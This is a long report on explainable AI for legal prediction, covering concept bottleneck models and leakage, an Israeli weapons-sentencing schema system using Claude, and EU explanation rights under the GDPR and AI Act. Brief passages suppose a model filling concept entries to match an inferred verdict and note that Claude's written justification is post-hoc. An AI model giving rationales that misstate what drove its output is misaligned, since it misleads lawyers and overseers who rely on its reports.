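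The program's accuracy of about 91% depended on people coding the factors. *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes* (Ashley and Brüninghaus, 2009) combined it with SMILE, which looks for the factors in descriptions of the facts. According to Bench-Capon, the combined system's accuracy was much closer to 70%, because finding the factors is the harder task.

Falakmasir and Ashley (2017), in *Utilizing Vector Space Models for Identifying Legal Factors from Text*, used 172 trade-secret opinions that experts had labelled with factors. They trained a separate classifier for each factor on 70% of the opinions and tested it on the rest. One of their two best methods, which weighs the verbs in an opinion, had an average F1 of 0.59. About four in five of the factors it reported were correct, but it found only about half of the factors that were there. It did well on security measures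 (0.83) and worse on agreements not to disclose (0.56), where it found 7 of 16. It found none of the ten cases in which the plaintiff had taken no security measures.

Missing one factor can change the prediction. If a program missed Teska's agreement, the only factor left on the confidential relationship would be Orrin's disclosure, which favours Teska. With no sign of improper means either, Issue-Based Prediction would probably predict a win for Teska. Current language models interpret text far better than these classifiers, which mostly counted words. The near-perfect probes for the same factors are encouraging too, though Zhang and Ashley tested them only on short synthetic passages.

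#### A program for fair-trial cases

*Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) describes a similar system for Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The system's structure comes from the ECtHR's guides. A user answers questions such as whether the defendant was prevented from seeing a lawyer, and the program works upwards from the answers to the verdict, printing each finding along the way. For example, to count as fair and public, a trial must pass six tests: reasonable length, an independent and impartial court, a public hearing, equality between the parties, access to a court and legal certainty.

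The program agreed with the Court in 97% of 40 cases. Thirty of the cases were new to it, half of them violations, and it made one mistake among these, in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*. Collenette and colleagues traced it to one factor they had entered wrongly. They could hardly have located the cause so exactly with an ordinary neural network.

The 97% result is weak evidence of how well the system can forecast. The team took the factors from published judgments, where the Court had already done the hardest part of the work by explaining what was wrong with the trial. They compare their result with 84% for an earlier machine-learning system on Article 6 cases, but that system worked from the text without anyone picking out the factors for it.

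Collenette and colleagues want machine learning to take over entering the factors and leave the legal reasoning to the rules. In *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had people label cases according to a rule-based model of this kind, to train systems to enter the factors. SCALE, the labelling method for domain-name disputes, also predicts from labels that software assigns to the text.

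### Leakage

A concept bottleneck is useful as an explanation only if each score represents only the concept it is named after. *Leakage* occurs when a score also carries other information about the input and the predictor *f* uses it.

This can happen because a concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or a no. Suppose a jointly trained model gives "nondisclosure agreement" a score of 0.95 in most cases with a signed agreement, but only 0.80 if the judgment also says that the plaintiff "failed to" do something. If the weight on this concept is 10, the difference of 0.15 changes the total by 1.5 points, as much as the entry for reverse engineering in the earlier example. The judge's wording could therefore lower Orrin's chance from 88% to 62%, while the screen shows "agreement: present" in both cases.

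Leakage also makes interventions misleading. If Orrin's lawyer confirms the agreement by setting its score to 1, she adds 2 points and the chance rises from 62% to 92%, although the model had already listed the agreement as present. She would conclude that the agreement matters a great deal, when she has mainly removed the information about the "failed to" sentence that had leaked into its score.

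Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of leakage. They retrained the x-ray models with only one of the ten findings at a time and compared each model with a predictor that received the radiologists' true value for that finding. The table shows the typical error in the arthritis grade for the tenth finding, where the contrast is greatest, and for all ten together.

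| Model | Tenth finding only | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true values | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one finding as with ten, and far better than it could have using only that finding's true value. The model's score for that finding must therefore have contained much other information about the knee. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of each of the other nine findings.

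Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. Even independent training doesn't completely exclude leakage. On the first finding, the independent model had an error of 0.58, compared with 0.62 for the true value, possibly because radiologists record whole grades, while the model can give a score in between, which contains more information about the knee.

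The right-hand column shows that the error falls to 0.16 when the models are given all ten true values, so most of the errors came from reading the x-ray rather than from predicting the grade from the findings. The legal systems are also weak at identifying the concepts in their input.

With leakage, a prediction still follows from the concept scores by simple arithmetic, but the scores don't accurately represent the concepts they are named after. This matters in law because a lawyer can only argue about the named concepts.

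#### Leakage from the wording of judgments

Passing on a yes or no instead of a score leaves much less room for hidden information, but legal texts can reveal the outcome before the model has computed any score. In Falakmasir and Ashley's study, the top five terms for the factor "bribed an employee" include "enjoined" and "affirmed", which have nothing to do with bribery. Courts enjoin a defendant when they grant the plaintiff an order against them. The list for the use of restricted materials includes "erred" and "prevailing". With only 13 training cases for bribery, some of these terms may be there by chance. If they aren't, the program would tend to report a factor favouring the plaintiff because the plaintiff had won, and the rules would then predict a win that the text had already revealed.

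Developers can reduce this risk by giving the concept estimator only the facts, not the court's reasoning. They can also test for it by rewording a "failed to" sentence without changing the facts and checking whether any concept changes.

### Bottlenecks built on language models

Labelling thousands of cases with concepts is expensive, so recent work often uses software to find the concepts. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ECO-Concept, which adds 20 initially meaningless concepts to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. During training, each concept comes to respond to certain parts of a text, and the classifier receives only each concept's total response.

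Unusually, training uses another language model to check whether the concepts make sense. GPT-4o receives the passages that most strongly activate a concept and describes what they have in common. A smaller model then uses this description to highlight matching words in other texts. Training penalises differences between these highlights and the words that actually activate the concept, most heavily for the concepts that most influence the predictions.

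ECO-Concept was at least as accurate as ordinary RoBERTa on seven tasks, such as sorting news and rating reviews. Its explanations also helped people predict its output. On beer reviews, participants predicted correctly 98% of the time with explanations and 81% without. This test did not measure whether they could tell when the model was wrong. Depending on the task, 15% to 40% of the concepts had no clear meaning. Leakage is also a risk because the concepts and the classifier are trained together.

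*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao et al., 2026) builds a bottleneck from the features of a sparse autoencoder. It first trains an ordinary classifier, the "teacher", on a language model's activations. It then adds features to the bottleneck one at a time, each time choosing the feature that best accounts for the remaining differences from the teacher's output. On news articles, using Google's Gemma, about 94 features were enough for 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear probe on all 31,477 active features. On sentences from medical abstracts, 100 features reached 76.0% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for the full set.

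A lawyer could realistically review 100 features, but it is less certain that she would understand them. When a language model used short descriptions of the features to predict their activity in new texts, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with the actual activity. A legally important distinction may also have no feature of its own. In the trade-secret experiment, the smallest model had no feature for the distinction between the two kinds of reverse engineering.

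Stammer and colleagues point out that their method selects features for agreement with the teacher rather than for correctness. If the teacher relies on "failed to", the bottleneck will probably include a feature for it. This is arguably a strength for a legal user, who can easily spot and remove that feature from a list of 100. Stammer and colleagues also argue that their design limits leakage because each concept is a single number that cannot be negative. They argue that converting these numbers to discrete values limits leakage further, though the bottleneck then usually needs more concepts.

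A simpler approach is to ask a large language model about each concept. Sun and colleagues mention the Text Bottleneck Model of 2023, in which a language model both proposes the concepts and decides how far each one applies to a text. They object that how the model makes this decision remains a black box. The objection is weaker in law, because a lawyer who reads "nondisclosure agreement: present" can check the file without knowing how the model found it. Developers could also take the concepts from an expert schema, such as the one for Israeli weapons cases, instead of from the model.

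However, a model that reads the whole file could infer who should win and then fill in the doubtful entries to match. Asking about each concept in a separate prompt and accepting only yes or no answers would make this harder but not impossible.

### Do people make better decisions with a bottleneck?

The best evidence comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, September 2026), which tested 705 members of the public on two tasks. One group decided whether emails were fraudulent, and the other decided which of two sparrow species was in a photograph. The email task was familiar, but its concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were partly a matter of opinion. The sparrow task was unfamiliar, but anyone could check a concept such as "striped chest" by looking.

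Each participant classified ten items with one of four kinds of support. The team chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten. The bottleneck had six concepts, which the team had trained independently of the final prediction.

| Support | Correct, emails | Correct, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

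People did better with concepts than with no help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. They barely beat the 80% they would have scored by always accepting that answer.

The results were more promising when the model misjudged an email. Participants who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time. Lawyers most need help when the model is wrong, although the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Participants also changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email task, where the concepts were vaguer, they changed 22% and 9%, and trials with corrections were no more accurate than trials without.

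About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues take this as evidence that actively using the concepts helps, but it is weak evidence because people who bother to change concepts are probably more careful anyway. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the same kind of participant made no difference in the email task, but careful people may have had more to gain in the sparrow task because it was unfamiliar.

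Participants who changed concepts were slightly less inclined to agree that the model could outperform a novice. This caution might be useful in a legal office, since some of the model's predictions will be wrong.

None of these studies had lawyers try a bottleneck built on a current large language model. The closest work is two surveys by Collenette and colleagues, who asked first 3 and then 14 ECtHR lawyers to try a rule-based program, with no language model, that advises whether an application is admissible. Most of the 14 thought that the program's explanations justified its answers and that it would save them time. One wanted it to cite the leading cases. The surveys recorded the lawyers' opinions but did not measure whether the program improved their decisions.

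The results on emails and sparrows are also hard to apply to lawyers. Bogani and colleagues expect bottlenecks to help most when users find the task difficult and the concepts are easy to check. Predicting a judgment is difficult. Some legal concepts, such as a signed agreement, are about as easy to check as a striped chest, but the parties often disagree about others, such as reasonable efforts to keep a secret.

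## A conceptual model for comparing Israeli weapons cases

Bragilovski, Erza and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Conceptual Modeling in Explainable AI*, had three Israeli prosecutors write down what makes two weapons cases similar. Language models fill in the resulting schema for each case and then compare the entries. The system finds earlier cases that a lawyer can use to argue for a sentence, but does not predict the sentence itself. Bragilovski and colleagues report that it works better than a "black box" and that lawyers can understand its results. The schema makes the system's mistakes unusually easy to find, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is weak.

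### Why sentencing depends on similar cases

Israel's sentencing law, reformed in 2012, guides courts "by words rather than numbers" (Roberts and Gazal-Ayal, *Statutory Sentencing Reform in Israel*, 2013), whereas American jurisdictions often use a grid of presumptive sentences. The court sets an appropriate range for the individual case and then normally chooses a sentence within it. When setting the range, it must consider the social value that the offence harmed, the extent of the harm, the sentencing policy in force and the circumstances of the offence (*State of Israel v. Ofir Hai Aharon*, 2025). Lawyers show the current policy by citing sentences from comparable cases.

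Levush (2017), in *Israel*, describes this process in the case of a soldier whom a military court had convicted of manslaughter for shooting an injured Palestinian attacker. Both sides cited earlier sentences, which the court reviewed. Two judges then set a range of 18 to 48 months in prison, while the third preferred 30 to 60. The judges had the same precedents but disagreed about how much weight to give the sanctity of life and the tense situation at the scene. Even a perfect search for similar cases would not have settled their disagreement. *State of Israel v. Avi Motula* (2020) similarly quotes an earlier ruling that the customary and appropriate ranges are not identical.

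Sentencing avoids one difficulty of legal outcome prediction, which is that the facts may still be in dispute. The court convicted the soldier seven weeks before it sentenced him, so a lawyer looking for similar cases after the conviction could work from the court's findings on the main facts.

According to Bragilovski and colleagues, Israeli lawyers look for such cases in their own spreadsheets, search databases by keyword or ask colleagues. All three methods are slow, and a lawyer who relies on them can easily miss cases that would hurt her argument.

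### What the prosecutors wrote down

The three prosecutors, district attorneys from the Ministry of Justice, began with five broad categories for the sentences in a judgment: the circumstances of the offence, confession, punishment, general circumstances and irrelevant material. They then divided the first category into the details they wanted to compare. The table shows the six entries in the published examples.

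| Entry | Examples of possible values |
|---|---|
| Weapon type | Pistol, submachine gun, assault rifle, grenade |
| Weapon status | Dismantled, separated from ammunition, bullet in the barrel |
| Purpose | Wedding, conflict, self-defence |
| Use | Shooting |
| How the defendant held it | On the body, in the car, at home, hidden |
| How the defendant obtained it | None given |

The schema also contains questions for a language model to answer, such as "What is the type of weapon?" The prosecutors helped order the possible values by severity. A pistol is less severe than a submachine gun, for example, and a dismantled weapon is less severe than one separated from its ammunition.

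Writing down the schema was useful even before any software ran. The prosecutors usually compared cases as a whole and found it hard to say exactly what made two of them alike. With the schema, two lawyers who disagree about a precedent can identify which entry they disagree about.

Such a conceptual model also gives each entry a fixed meaning. A lawyer who reads "separated from ammunition" can look up the alternatives and see which are worse under the schema. Highlighted passages and free-form written reasons have no such list.

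### From a sentence to an entry

The team collected 137 judgments from 2018 or later in which the most serious offence was illegally buying, selling, using or possessing a weapon. People labelled 3,200 sentences from these judgments by category, with high agreement (a kappa above 0.8), and filled in the correct entries by hand.

The first step is *sentence classification*. One of the paper's examples is "The defendant was charged with trafficking in M16 weapons". A first set of classifiers, built on the Hebrew language model DictaBERT, marks this sentence as describing the circumstances of the offence, and a second set marks it as relevant to weapon type and use. Two levels of classifiers worked better than one, which Bragilovski and colleagues present as a benefit of the schema's hierarchy. But the advantage shrank considerably in further experiments with many more labelled sentences, so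 the hierarchy seems to help most when labels are scarce.

In the *extraction* stage, a language model receives the sentence, the matching question, and a list of permitted answers. For the M16 sentence, it returns "submachine gun". The paper presents this as an ordinary result, but an M16 is an assault rifle, and "assault rifle" was on the list.

Bragilovski and colleagues score extraction with the Dice coefficient, which measures how far the model's values overlap with the correct ones:

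overlap = 2 × number of shared values / (number of model's values + number of correct values)

If the defendant kept the gun on his body, in the car and hidden, and the model returns only the first two, the overlap is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. The table compares the best model, the Hebrew-language Dicta 2.0, with Anthropic's Claude 3 and regular expressions (fixed search patterns).

| Entry | Dicta 2.0 | Claude 3 | Search patterns |
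|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon type | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Weapon status | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Purpose | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Use | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| How held | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| How obtained | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The team regards any score above 0.6 as at least medium quality. The score for weapon status is well below that, and the language models did no better on it than the search patterns. The terminology may be part of the difficulty, because the prompt has to explain the difference between a weapon with a loaded magazine and one with a bullet in the barrel. The models are fairly old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

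### Two shootings compared

For the last stage, the team rated the similarity of 156 pairs of cases from 1 to 5 and counted a pair as similar if it scored 3 or more. They then tried to reproduce these labels in two ways. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the overlap scores between the two cases' entries. They also gave Claude the entries and asked it to compare them, without training it on rated pairs.

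| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Out of every 100 pairs that people considered similar, Claude would find 68 and the forest 57. Claude would also wrongly suggest about 32 other pairs, compared with 24 for the forest. A lawyer who has to read every suggestion might still prefer Claude, since missing a good precedent is usually worse for her than reading a bad one. The difference between the methods is uncertain, though, because if half of the 156 pairs were similar, the gap in recall would be only about nine pairs.

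The paper prints Claude's answer for one pair, with these entries:

| Entry | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon type | Pistol | Improvised submachine gun |
| Weapon status | Functional | Separated from ammunition |
| Purpose | Conflict | Conflict |
| Use | Shooting | Shooting |
| How held | On the body | On the body, in the car, hidden |

Claude judges the cases similar. It justifies this by writing that both defendants carried a weapon on their bodies and fired it in a conflict, and that these facts matter more than the differences in weapon type.

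A lawyer can check each of these points against the two judgments. She might start with the second weapon's status, because the entry describes the gun as separated from its ammunition even though someone fired it. The entry may describe the gun as the police found it, or it may be an extraction error. She could find out by reading one passage, which is far quicker than rereading both judgments to work out why a program matched them.

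She might also question the conclusion. The forest's predictions of "not similar" depended mostly on weapon type, weapon status and how the defendant held the weapon, and these two cases differ on all three. The forest might therefore have labeled this pair "not similar", although Claude labeled it "similar". The paper does not give the human rating for this pair, so it is unclear which label would have been right.

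### How errors pass down the pipeline

Each stage can use only the previous stage's output. If the system compares the M16 case with one involving a real submachine gun, the extraction error makes the weapon types match, and Claude may write that both defendants had submachine guns. Claude would have no way to discover that this is false, because the statement matches the input it received.

A comparison uses six entries from each of two cases, so mistakes can accumulate quickly. If each entry independently had an 80% chance of being right, all 12 would be right only 7% of the time. Many errors would be harmless, but a wrong weapon type might not be.

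Missing information can make cases look more alike. If the classifiers overlook the sentence about how a defendant obtained his gun, the language model isn't asked the question and the entry stays blank. In the published examples, two blank entries count as a perfect match, so overlooking this information in both cases could raise the forest's estimate of their similarity.

Bragilovski and colleagues measured the combined effect by running the comparison on three versions of the entries: ones people filled in, ones the model extracted from correctly classified sentences, and ones the fully automatic pipeline produced. F1 and accuracy fell each time automatic output replaced human work. The 0.68 in the table above appears to come from the hand-made entries, so a lawyer using the whole system should expect worse results.

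A small extraction error could mislead a court. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025), which concerns Chinese sentencing, warns that software may find the phrase "self-defense" and miss the negation after it. In the Israeli schema, this could produce the entry "purpose: self-defence" even though the judge rejected that excuse. The system would then match the case with those of people who had armed themselves out of fear, and a defence lawyer might cite their lighter sentences.

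Extracting the punishment is another likely source of error. The schema has categories for the punishment and its range, but the published version has no questions for extracting them, and the team did not test this step. *Automated Extraction of Sentencing Decisions from Court Cases in the Hebrew Language* (Wenger, Kalir and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem for sexual-assault cases but leaves distinguishing probation from actual imprisonment to future work. Confusing the two would badly distort a list of precedents.

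One remedy is to attach the source passage to each entry. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) describes a system for traffic offences such as drunk driving that requires its language model to link every sentencing factor to the exact passage it came from. A person must validate the factors before the system applies formal rules to them. In the Israeli system, a reviewer who saw "submachine gun" next to the words "M16 weapons" could correct the entry in seconds. Review would take up some of the time the system is meant to save, but checking entries against quoted sentences should still be much faster than filling them in from scratch.

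### What the 10% improvement measures

The paper's main result is that the schema-based system beats black-box AI, in this case fastText, by 10% in F1. FastText, which Facebook released in 2016, represents words as lists of numbers, and the team used it to compare whole judgments without the schema. This method can rate two judgments as similar because their judges write alike, even if one defendant hid a pistol at home and the other fired a rifle in the street.

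FastText labelled most pairs as similar, which gave it high recall and very low precision. This strategy can still produce a fairly high F1. If 45% of the pairs were similar, labelling every pair as similar would give an F1 of 0.62, close to the forest's 0.63. Bragilovski and colleagues do not state the actual share. Their other comparison, a gain of about 20% in accuracy, is somewhat better evidence that the system can distinguish similar cases from different ones.

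Neither figure isolates the schema's contribution, because the full system also uses Claude, a far more capable model than the baseline. The obvious control would be to give Claude the full text of both judgments and ask the same question. The team tried GPT-based models without the schema and found that they matched cases by superficial wording, but the paper gives no scores for them. Another useful control would list the prosecutors' factors in a single prompt, as the Copenhagen researchers did with the Article 10 test. If Claude did equally well that way, the schema would still matter, but the three-stage pipeline would be harder to justify.

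### A written rationale that a lawyer can check

As in a concept bottleneck model, the final comparison depends only on the entries. Because the entries take their values from fixed lists, little leakage is possible. This supports the claim by Bragilovski and colleagues that the schema steers the system away from irrelevant patterns, although they did not test for bias.

Earlier researchers used conceptual models to help people understand AI models that already existed. As Bragilovski and colleagues summarise this work, Roman Lukyanenko and his co-authors developed a method called superimposition, which maps a trained model's weights onto the concepts of a domain. If a sentencing model had separate inputs for calibre, magazine size and rate of fire, for example, superimposition could present their weights together under "weapon type". Wolfgang Maass, Lukyanenko and others later calculated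 how much each concept contributes to a model's output, so that experts could see where the model departs from their own knowledge. In the Israeli system, the schema instead determines what information the final model receives.

However, it does not determine how Claude weighs the entries. Claude first writes an analysis, then gives a score of 0 or 1, and then writes its justification. The analysis may have influenced the score, but the justification is still a post-hoc rationale. In the printed example, the justification also mentions a difference in "specific offense categorization", although no entry records a category of offence.

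The forest's explanations have a different weakness, in that some of the overlap scores the model uses are puzzling. In the published examples, a weapon separated from its ammunition has an overlap of 0.62 with one that has a bullet in the barrel, but an overlap of 0 with a working weapon. Neither the formula above nor the order of severity explains both numbers. A lawyer could follow the model's rules exactly and still not understand why two cases counted as close.

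Claude's justification would be easy to test, because the schema reduces each case to a few entries. A researcher could start with two identical cases and make them differ on every possible combination of the six entries, which requires only 64 versions. If the verdict changed whenever the weapon types differed, but the justifications still focused on the shared purpose, the justifications would be misleading. Bragilovski and colleagues did not run this test, which would also avoid the awkward rewriting that made it hard to change one fact at a time in a full case file.

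It is also unknown whether lawyers benefit from these explanations. The attorneys told the team that they could inspect intermediate results, follow how each part affected the recommendation and discuss problems in familiar legal terms. This feedback is encouraging, but the attorneys had helped build the schema, so they already knew its categories and had reason to like it. A lawyer seeing it for the first time might find it much less clear. The team ran no controlled trial comparing these explanations with post-hoc rationales.

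A good comparison for such a trial is the approach in *An interpretability framework for Similar case matching* (2023), which explains a match by pairing corresponding sentences from the two cases. The reader sees the courts' own words, which preserve details such as the use of an M16, but has to work out why the paired sentences matter. Showing the entries next to their source sentences would combine the strengths of both approaches.

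### The costs of building and keeping a schema

Bragilovski and colleagues report that building the schema took several rounds of work between lawyers and developers, and that the team had to label thousands of sentences by hand. A second schema, for drug offences, took far less time, which suggests that much of the initial work does not have to be repeated for each new schema. They do not report how accurately the system fills in the drug schema or finds similar drug cases.

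#### Changes in the law

A change in the law can make a precedent misleading even when its facts match. In December 2021, Israel's *Penal Law (Amendment No. 140)* (2021) introduced a temporary minimum sentence for several weapons offences. The minimum is a quarter of the maximum sentence, unless the court records special reasons for leniency. For illegal possession, which has a maximum of seven years, the minimum is 21 months. *Penal Law (Amendment No. 140) (Amendment)* (2025) extended the rule to 31 December 2026.

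The government's notes to the extension bill, *Penal Law (Amendment No. 140) (Amendment) Bill* (2024), describe a consistent trend towards harsher sentences and cite trial courts that explicitly gave little weight to sentencing levels from before the change. But the judgments the team used go back to 2018, and the published entries do not include a date. The system could match a defendant from 2024 with one from 2019 on every entry, and the 2024 defendant's lawyer would then rely on a sentence that the court might largely disregard.

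Adding the dates of the offence and the judgment to the schema would be easier than noticing that a change in the law requires them. A lawyer can at least read the schema and see that the dates are missing, which she could not do with fastText.

#### The prosecutors' point of view

The schema reflects the views of three people who all worked for the prosecution. Prosecutors may have institutional reasons to regard weapons offences as serious. Shai Nitzan, then State Prosecutor, recommended one to three years in prison for possessing an unlicensed firearm, according to The Times of Israel's *State prosecutor urges tougher penalties for illegal firearms*. Defence lawyers might have ordered some values differently or added an entry for whether the defendant was keeping the gun for someone else, though this does not show that the schema is biased.

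Bragilovski and colleagues say that subjectivity was a noticeable problem when attorneys labelled sentences and ranked the importance of concepts, and they recommend using a more varied group. They report how much the annotators agreed on the sentence labels, but not on the similarity ratings. If experienced lawyers often disagree about which cases are similar, Claude's score of 0.68 might be close to the best achievable, but it would also mean less, because other raters could have given different answers.

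#### Facts with no entry

Some omissions are justified. Levush explains that an Israeli court considers the defendant's personal circumstances mainly after it has set the range, so a tool for finding the range can reasonably ignore his family or health. Omitting circumstances of the offence is harder to justify. In the soldier's case, the court gave weight to the lack of prior planning, but the published schema has no entry for it.

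The schema also doesn't record the number of weapons. The government's *Bill on Dealing with Weapons Offences* (2025) proposed raising the maximum sentence for possession from seven to twelve years when the defendant has five or more weapons. It also proposed treating a dismantled weapon as a complete one when deciding which offence applies, because criminals often take guns apart to store or carry them. Courts could still consider a dismantled weapon less dangerous when they set the sentencing range, but the prosecutors who put it below other weapons in the schema would have to reconsider that ranking.

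If one defendant had one pistol in his car and another had six, the system would assign both cases the same weapon type and might well call them similar. Claude's justification could describe every entry accurately without mentioning that the number of guns differed.

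## What the law says an explanation must contain

A defence lawyer can object to a gap in the weapons schema only if someone shows her the schema. An organisation that bases a decision on an AI system may have to explain that decision under two European Union laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, and the newer AI Act. American rule-makers have concentrated instead on when courts should admit AI output as evidence.

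### A refused phone contract

The main case on the GDPR is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide it. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to withhold anything beyond what it had already told her.

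The credit-scoring company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was not enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" requires.

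The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used, however complex the calculation. For a credit profile like hers, a national court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

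These requirements follow from the purpose of the right to an explanation, which is to help people contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows. They can hardly do so without understanding the reasons. If the agency's actual assessment differed from the "equal weighting" it had described, the agency had to explain how it reached that assessment.

### Which explanations could meet the standard?

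The right covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lawyer who reads a forecast and then advises her client is making her own decision. But a score can itself count as the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that in *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court of Justice treated credit scoring as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to contract with someone.

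Suppose a legal-expenses insurer pays for complaints to the ECtHR only if a model predicts a violation in more than half of its runs. An Austrian builder has waited nine years for a ruling on his wages, like the Georgian builder in the earlier example. The model predicts a violation in 40 of 100 runs for the Austrian and 80 for the Georgian, so the insurer turns the Austrian down. The GDPR right would arguably apply, since losing funding for a human-rights complaint seems at least as serious as losing a €10 phone contract.

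| What the insurer could send him | Concise and intelligible? | What was actually applied? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | No | Yes |
| A list of hundreds of SAE features | Probably not | Only if the prediction depends on them |
| Highlighted passages | If they are readable | Unknown without further tests |
| The model's written reasons | Yes | Unknown without further tests |
| The effect of changing his facts | Yes | Yes, for the facts changed |
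| A few concepts and their weights | Yes | Yes, if the model predicts from them alone without leakage |

Written reasons satisfy only half of the standard. Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weighting was short and clear, but apparently did not describe how the agency reached the result that mattered. An insurer that forwards a fluent paragraph about court delays would have the same problem unless it had checked that the delay affected the prediction. The Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" is close in meaning to "faithfulness", a word the Court did not use.

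Reporting the effect of changed facts is closest to what the judges suggested. The builder would learn that a Georgian with the same case would have received the money, which would give him a strong ground for a challenge. But the judgment does not specify which changes a company must report. The insurer might truthfully tell him that a claim for €12,000 instead of €9,000 would have made no difference, and never mention nationality.

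A short list of concepts also lets a user correct its entries. The GDPR separately gives people access to data about them, partly so that they can have mistakes corrected. The Court of Justice indicated that this access extends to a credit profile that a company generated itself. By the same logic, the builder could probably ask to see an entry such as "applicant caused the delay" and demand a correction.

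The ruling on trade secrets may matter most for closed models. Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice rejected this blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. For example, an authority might examine the model's predictions for similar applicants without the company having to publish them.

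### Judges' tools and lawyers' tools

Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a human makes the final decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system, for most of the system categories in Annex III to the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

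The duty to explain falls on the *deployer*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this is whoever uses the system under their own authority, so a court that uses a prediction tool must provide the explanation, not the company that built the tool. Article 86 also seems to require less detail about the system than the GDPR does. A judge could describe what the tool was for and how much weight she gave it, then set out her own reasons. It is unclear whether she would also have to explain why the tool predicted what it did.

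Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not give the person the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already provides a similar right.

Point 8(a) of Annex III lists systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this point with examples. They are a consultation draft, so the final version may differ.

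| Use | High-risk under point 8(a)? |
|---|---|
| A judge's tool drafts a ruling from the facts and submissions | Yes |
| A judge's tool analyses the facts and suggests precedents | Yes |
| An expert appointed by the court uses AI to analyse the case | It can be |
| A judge's tool only searches case law by keyword | No |
| An expert appointed by one party uses AI to analyse the case | No |
| A law firm forecasts its own client's case | No |

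A tool that predicts the outcome for a judge would almost certainly be high-risk, because the draft interprets "applying the law" broadly enough to include tools that don't recommend a decision. Adding a human reviewer would not by itself change the classification, and developers can't avoid it by splitting a system into parts. In one of the European Commission's examples, software extracts the facts of a claim, finds similar decisions and suggests text for the ruling. Extraction alone could be exempt as a preparatory task, but the complete system is high-risk. Something like the Israeli weapons system would probably be high-risk for the same reason if a European judge used it.

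Point 8(a) would not cover a defence lawyer's use of the same software to prepare her arguments, because she does not act on the court's behalf. Her client would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of her forecasts, however much he relied on them. The insurer's model also appears to fall outside Annex III, which covers credit scoring and life and health insurance but apparently not legal expenses insurance, so the builder would have to rely on the GDPR.

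### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the administration of justice among the affected areas.

The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, so people may already have the right to an explanation, since the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Someone who invoked Article 86 before then could lose for that reason.

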